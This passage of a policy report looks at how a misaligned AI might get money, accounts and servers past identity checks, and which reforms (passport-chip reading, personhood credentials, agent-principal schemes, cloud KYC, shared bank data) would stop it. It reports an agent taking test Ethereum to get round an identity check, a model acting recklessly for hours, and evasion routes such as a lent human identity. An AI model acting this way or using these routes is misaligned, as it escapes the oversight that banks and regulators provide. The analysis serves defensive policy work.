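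The blockchain data company Bitquery reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It found that two repetitive patterns made up 83% of the supposed agent payments. In one, a single wallet sent 13.2 million payments to the same address in 52 days, and in the other, a few hundred wallets made 5.7 million payments of one cent each. Bitquery treats the remaining 2.2 million payments a month as the true size of agent commerce, but by Hodge's reasoning many of those could also come from ordinary scripts.

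Hodge estimates that agents move only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. That estimate is of what agents spend, and they may earn even less. Most presumably work for people who supplied the money.

The same analysis also shows that an AI outside human control would be hard to spot, because its payments would look the same on the blockchain as those of a scheduled script. The average x402 payment is about 26 cents, far below the $3,000 at which US firms must pass on a sender's details. A bank's monitoring system might flag the very large number of payments, but the payments don't have to go through a bank. The main remaining control is that the issuer of USDC, the dollar stablecoin that makes up 99.6% of the money, can freeze it.

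An agent may also take what it needs without buying it. *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, 2026) describes a case from October. Test tokens are practice money with no market value, so the agent gained no real wealth, but it got what the task required without having to pass an identity check.

### Which obstacles would stop a more capable, misaligned AI?

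There is little direct evidence of how a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, would fare against a bank's identity checks, because researchers cannot lawfully let an agent present forged documents. Their agents are either told not to cheat, as Tenner was, or start with an account that a human has opened. A simulation can test whether an agent is willing to lie, but not whether a real bank would believe the lie.

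Obstacles that depend on an agent's lack of skill, most clearly CAPTCHAs, will weaken as models improve. Waiting periods won't, because a seven-day minimum for new accounts delays every applicant equally, however skilled. An identity check is partly a test of skill, since a better model can produce a better fake, but even a very capable AI has no genuine passport and cannot visit a branch.

Refusals are the least dependable obstacle, because they come from training that would have at least partly failed if the AI were misaligned. Some refusals might survive that failure. Mythos 5, for example, acted recklessly for hours but usually stopped when told plainly that its target was real. A misaligned AI might also refuse to use a forged document because it could be exposed, and prefer to work through a willing human's account, which would look like honesty to an observer.

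An AI that could run many copies of itself would also need only one that was willing to take harmful action to get past an identity check, so the refusal rate for a single agent may understate the risk. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer Claude models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. If each of ten copies had a 30% chance of taking such action when faced with an identity check, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The real figure could be much lower, because copies of one model tend to make similar choices.

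The agents that didn't need to pass an identity check still made no money, because they had no customers. A more capable AI would probably find some. It could then save its earnings in a wallet or use a helper's account. But it would also start to need things that today's agents don't, such as a way to turn large amounts of cryptocurrency into ordinary money, or a second account when the first began to look unusual. Identity checks could therefore stop a successful AI more often than they have stopped these agents.

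## Which reforms would make identity checks harder for an AI to pass?

Banks that read the chip in a passport or meet the customer in person could keep out most AIs that invent a person or use stolen documents. Neither measure would stop a real person from lending their identity to an AI. Continuing to check customers after they open an account is more likely to expose that person, but it intrudes more on honest customers.

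Suppose Owen, a delivery driver, owns a small software company on paper. An AI writes the software, deals with the clients and decides how to spend the money, while Owen keeps €200 a month for the use of his name. He believes he is helping a businessman abroad. His passport is genuine, and he has never been in trouble.

### Chips, identity wallets and visits in person

Photographs of documents are the weakest part of a remote check. Most modern passports and many identity cards also contain a chip that holds the owner's details, portrait and a digital signature from the issuing government. A phone can read the chip and check the signature against the government's published key. If a forger changes even one letter of the name, the signature no longer matches. Many chips also hold a secret key that never leaves them, which lets a phone detect when the data has been copied to another chip.

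Checking the chip in an identity document would defeat most forgeries, but not every country's cards have one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that online checks of American identity cards often rely on a photo or video, which software can fake. Mobile driving licences could partly solve this problem. A state's licensing office signs the driver's details, and a key stored in the driver's phone shows that nobody has copied them to another device. Many US states now issue these licences, but banks need another method for people without one.

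The European Union wants to offer all its residents something similar, a digital identity wallet app that stores documents, not money. Member states have until 24 December 2026 to launch one, but only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). A Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) says practically no country will meet the deadline. The European Commission is still working on the certification requirements.

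EU law gives banks until about the end of 2027 to accept the wallet, but customers will not have to use it. Someone with a forged passport could therefore still choose a weaker check, unless banks stopped offering it to people who could use a stronger one.

Banks could also try to detect injected video. The EU's cybersecurity agency has suggested checking a video's frame rate, for example, but Adler and colleagues doubt that such clues will keep working. A camera app that signs each image at capture gives stronger evidence, as long as nobody has tampered with the phone.

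Requiring applicants to visit a branch would stop an AI from using a generated face. NIST's 2025 identity guidelines set three levels of assurance, and the lower two allow remote checks. The highest requires an attended session on site, in which a trained employee deals with the applicant and collects a biometric, such as a fingerprint or a photograph of the face. Few online banks would want to pay for branches to meet that level.

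Owen passes all these checks because they test his identity, and he is using his real one. They might expose the arrangement later if the bank repeated them. If he had to approve every payment above €1,000 with a face scan, the AI would have to wait for him, and he would see how much money was moving. He could still approve everything, but he would find it harder to ignore what the company was doing.

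Stricter checks also shut out honest people. About 850 million people, roughly one in ten, have no official identification, according to Adler and colleagues. An in-person visit can help some of them, as India's small accounts do. It is a better fallback than a weaker online check because it still requires a human, but it is hard on people who live far from a branch or cannot easily travel. India's Supreme Court has also ruled that banks may not require Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, to open an account, which limits how far they can rely on a single system.

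Privacy is the other main objection. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups fear the EU wallet could make Europeans easier to track. The wallet changes little for privacy at a bank, which must know the customer's name anyway. The larger danger is that shops and websites that never needed a name will start asking for one once people can prove their identity with a tap.

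### Proving that you are a person, and nothing more

A website that wants to keep out bots usually needs to know only that a visitor is human and hasn't already signed up. Adler and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, proposed a digital "personhood credential" that would prove both without revealing the person's name. Each issuer would give a person at most one, and neither the issuer nor the websites could trace where the person used it.

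One version would work like this:

1. Owen applies to an issuer, which checks that he is a real person and has not enrolled before. It might read his passport's chip.
2. His phone creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones.
3. When Owen joins a website, his phone proves that it holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one.
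4. His phone also combines the private key with the website's name to produce a code called a *nullifier*.
5. The website stores the nullifier. If Owen tries to join again, his phone produces the same code, and the website can refuse him.

The third step uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a simple version, the website sends a series of random challenges. Someone with a valid key can answer all of them, but someone without one has only a 50% chance of guessing each answer. After 20 challenges, their chance of passing is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The answers don't help the website work out the key.

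The fourth step uses a one-way function, *H*, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse:

nullifier = *H*(private key, website's name)

A key always produces the same code for a given website, so Owen can't pose as two people there. It produces a different code for each website, so sites can't compare codes to find out that they share a customer.

The proposal assumes that an AI cannot pass as a person offline and cannot break the best cryptography. The assumption about cryptography looks less secure than it did in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which methods were affected, so it is unclear whether any identity documents or credentials are at risk. Designers could build credentials on NIST's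 newer post-quantum standards, which do not share the weaknesses. Replacing passport chips would take longer, because a passport issued this year may stay in use until 2036.

#### What would it stop?

A personhood credential would not be enough to open a bank account, because the bank has to know the customer's name and the credential hides it. It would matter more when an AI is trying to earn money, a stage at which CAPTCHAs and other bot tests now stop many agents. If a website required the credential, an AI that wanted a thousand accounts there would need many people's credentials instead of a thousand email addresses.

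The number of helpers an AI needs depends on how many issuers the website accepts. If the website accepts *k* issuers and allows one account per credential, *h* helpers can provide at most *h* × *k* accounts. With three issuers, an AI would need at least 34 helpers to get 100 accounts. Adler and colleagues accept that one person can open several accounts because they think a single issuer would have too much power over people's access to the internet.

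A credential also makes bans harder to evade. If a website bans Owen, he can't return with a new phone and email address unless he has a credential from another issuer. But the ban covers only that website, because the design prevents different websites from telling that they are dealing with the same person. This protects honest people from tracking, but it also stops websites from sharing information that might reveal an AI's other accounts.

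#### Lending, theft and sale

Owen could lend his credential as easily as his passport. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to AIs, to appear wherever one credential can verify an unlimited number of accounts. Limiting the number of accounts per credential would make each helper less useful and might raise the price they charge, since someone who sells their only credential can no longer use it. That loss would deter people less if they had no use for the credential anyway.

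Issuers could make credentials expire, so that holders have to prove again that they still control them. Suppose there is a 10% chance at each renewal that Owen refuses or doesn't answer. With one renewal a year, the AI has a 90% chance of still having the credential after a year. With monthly renewals, the chance falls to 28% (0.9¹²).

Frequent renewals would also inconvenience honest people. If each check wrongly rejected 2% of them, monthly checks would lock out 22% at least once a year (1 − 0.98¹²). Stolen credentials are hard to cancel unless the issuer keeps a record of who holds each one, which reduces privacy.

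#### World's iris scans

The best-known existing scheme is World, formerly Worldcoin, which reported 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. A device called an Orb photographs a person's irises, and the system checks whether that person has already enrolled. World made its identity app available to download in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but its "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb, according to *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (EconoTimes, 2026). *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World has also launched tools for banks, which combine liveness checks with cryptographic credentials and checks on AI agents.

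Because nearly everyone has irises, World could include many people who lack documents. But people can't replace their irises if the data leaks, and outsiders can't easily confirm that a scanner does only what its maker claims. World has published the designs of its scanner, the Orb, which helps but doesn't prove that every device follows them. Several governments have restricted World's data collection, though some later lifted the restrictions.

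An AI has no irises to scan, so it could not enrol by itself. Owen could visit an Orb in his lunch break.

### Who does the agent work for?

Proof that some human is behind an AI agent is not enough for many purposes, because someone cheated by the agent can't sue an anonymous person. Banks and sellers also want to know which person or company the agent acts for. Proposals to make agents identify a verified principal are often called "Know Your Agent".

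In *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, Ayers says firms should be able to establish what an agent is, confirm what it may do and for whom, hold somebody accountable for its actions, and monitor its behaviour. Ayers runs the identity verification company Socure, so he would benefit if firms agreed. He concedes that "even the strongest KYA [know your agent] framework collapses" without reliable checks on the human or company behind the agent.

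The large card networks have begun to build such systems. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests cryptographically so that merchants can check that it is legitimate. Mastercard's Agent Pay links an agent to a particular cardholder, using the same technology that replaces card numbers with tokens in phone payments. *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion piece in American Banker, says Agent Pay is already processing pilot payments in several countries. It argues that merchants need such signals because an agent's visits can look just like a bot attack, and reports that Visa recorded a 25% increase in malicious bot payments over six months.

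These schemes would stop an agent with no principal from using a card or posing as a registered agent. They would not stop Owen's agent, because it has a real cardholder behind it, and they don't cover payments from a self-hosted wallet.

#### A company's authority, in a form software can read

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for companies and other organisations. It now promotes a verifiable digital version of these codes that an AI agent could carry. In *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, GLEIF's chief executive, Kech (2026), says an agent should be able to prove which organisation it acts for and what authority it has, including the limits of that authority.

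For example, Owen's company could authorise an agent to spend up to €500 a day on servers until the end of March. The seller's software would confirm that the company exists and that Owen has the power to give this permission, then refuse any payment above the limit. In a dispute, Owen could not easily claim that the agent had acted without his knowledge.

The credential would be accurate, because Owen owns the company and did authorise the agent. The system would detect a problem only if the agent exceeded its limits, and a person who signs whatever the AI puts in front of them would approve any limits the AI proposed. The credential could still discourage Owen from helping, because his signature would make him easier to hold responsible.

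Few small companies could use the system today. More than 3.4 million organisations have the ordinary identifier, and not all of them have the verifiable version. FinCEN once expected about ten times as many companies, 32 million, to report their owners in the United States alone.

#### Do these rules bind only honest agents?

An AI that wanted to hide would not register as an agent. Delaware's proposal for AI-run companies has the same weakness. Even well-known companies do not always make their agents identify themselves. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026, and Amazon blocked it two weeks later. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Muse did not declare itself to be an AI while browsing. Meta replied that users had to approve every purchase, but Amazon had no way to confirm that.

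The identity company Proof has since released x401, a protocol that lets a website require an agent to identify whom it represents, based on a government ID and a biometric signature. This could give websites an alternative to blocking all agents, which would remove one reason for honest agents to pose as humans.

Adler and colleagues offer another reply, based on economics. If trustworthy agents can easily show who they work for, most will, and sellers can treat an agent that doesn't as suspicious. The argument holds as long as sellers can recognise an agent. If an AI uses Owen's account through an ordinary browser, the seller may think it is dealing with Owen. Rules for agents therefore depend on the older and harder task of telling software from people.

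### Should cloud companies identify their customers?

Identity checks at server companies would stop an AI from using cryptocurrency from its own wallet to rent machines anonymously. Banking reforms would do little to prevent this.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners (Miller & Chevalier, *Trade Compliance Flash*, 2024). According to the law firm Blank Rome, the rule would also have let the department restrict certain foreigners' access to cloud services. Cloud companies would have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

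BIS has apparently never finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by a company that sells identity checks, still described the rule as not yet final in 2026. By then, President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule.

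In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a narrower rule to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around US restrictions on advanced chips. It requires a licence to supply the chips to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips would reach about 1% of the threshold.

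None of the changes Morrison Foerster lists creates a general duty to identify cloud customers. The rule gives data centres a reason to find out where their largest customers are based, but it would not affect an AI that rented a few machines through Owen's company.

Even the 2024 proposal would have left a large gap, since it covered only foreign customers. A cloud company would have had to either check every customer's identity to be sure who was foreign or accept some customers' word that they were American. An AI could also rent from a provider in a country without such a rule, or use computing power that somebody else had paid for.

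A broader rule would force students, researchers and small businesses to hand over identity documents for ordinary purchases. Legislators could exempt customers who spend little, but the threshold would have to be very low to catch an AI that buys only a modest amount of computing. Each agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial used about $4,000 of computing a month, so a monthly threshold of $10,000 would miss an agent working alone. A threshold of $1,000 would catch that agent along with many small firms, unless the agent split its purchases among companies that didn't compare records.

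Owen's company would pass the cloud company's check on the first day, but the check would link his name to the servers. If a server later took part in an attack, investigators could trace it to Owen even if his bank had noticed nothing.

### What firms could see together

Owen looks ordinary to each firm that deals with him. One bank sees a small software company, another sees a second small company, and the cloud provider sees a customer who pays on time. If the firms combined their records, they might see that Owen is a delivery driver whose companies rent servers around the clock.

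US law already lets banks share information about suspected laundering, but they seldom cite it in their reports. The EU's new regulation will allow information-sharing partnerships from July 2027. In Singapore, six large banks have shared details of suspicious corporate customers since 2024 through COSMIC, a platform run by the central bank. Ayers wants governments to remove legal barriers to sharing information about fraud that firms have detected.

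Banks can share alerts or the records behind them, and the choice matters a great deal for someone like Owen. Shared alerts mainly help banks decide which of their existing suspicions to believe. In the earlier example of a bank with 10 million customers, of whom 1,000 use their accounts illicitly, fewer than 1% of the bank's alerts were right. Suppose a second bank serves the same people, has equally good software and makes independent mistakes. If the banks investigate only customers whom both have flagged:

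- True alerts: 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 810
- False alerts: 9,999,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 810 ÷ 1,810 ≈ 45%

They lose 90 true alerts but remove 99% of the false ones. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because banks use similar software and tend to make similar mistakes.

Sharing can also spread errors. If both banks closed the account of anyone either had flagged, about 199,000 honest customers would lose their accounts, twice as many as if one bank acted alone. Someone whom one bank had wrongly suspected might be unable to open an account anywhere. The banks could reduce this harm by treating a shared alert as a reason to investigate, and by letting customers correct mistakes. But banks are not allowed to reveal suspicious activity reports, so some customers would never learn what to correct.

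Neither approach to alerts would catch Owen if both of his accounts looked normal. The banks would have to compare ordinary records, such as addresses, devices and payees, before anyone suspected him. They might then notice him as soon as the second account opened. But they would also be examining millions of people they had no evidence against, which would reduce privacy much more than sharing alerts would.

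#### When banks drop whole groups

Banks sometimes refuse every customer of a type that is too expensive to check, a practice known as *de-risking*. Charities that work in war zones and money transmitters have often lost accounts this way. If regulators punished banks for serving AI-run companies, banks might refuse every one-person software business, including the many honest ones.

De-risking could also make an AI harder to find, because its helper might move to a less careful bank or the AI might rely more on cryptocurrency. Regulators could reduce this risk by counting investigations of individual customers in a bank's favour, and by not penalising a bank that made a reasonable check but missed something. Banks would then have less reason to refuse Owen's honest neighbours just to avoid him.

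### Routes and measures

The table assumes that each measure is in force at the firms an AI tries to use, and that those firms offer no easier alternative.

| Route | Stronger proof of a person | Personhood credentials | Agents tied to a principal | Cloud identity checks | Shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented person | Stops most at account opening | Stop it at enrolment | Stop it if the principal's identity is checked well | Stop server rental if the check is strong | Links repeated attempts |
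| A stolen identity with a generated face | A visit stops it; a chip helps unless the document is stolen too | Stop it if enrolment requires a visit | Little effect if the AI poses as a human | Stop server rental if the check is strong | Helps once the victim or a bank reports it |
| A bought account | No effect until the bank repeats the check | No effect until renewal | Little effect if the AI poses as the seller | Make the AI find an identity for the servers too | May reveal a sudden change of user |
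| Owen's lent identity | No effect at opening; a repeated check brings him back | Limit how many accounts he can provide | Make him easier to hold responsible | Link him to the servers from the first day | Alerts help after suspicion; records may reveal him at the second account |
| A self-hosted wallet and no bank | No effect until the AI needs an exchange or bank | Block websites that require one | Block sellers that require a principal | Stop direct rental of servers | Little effect until the money reaches a firm |
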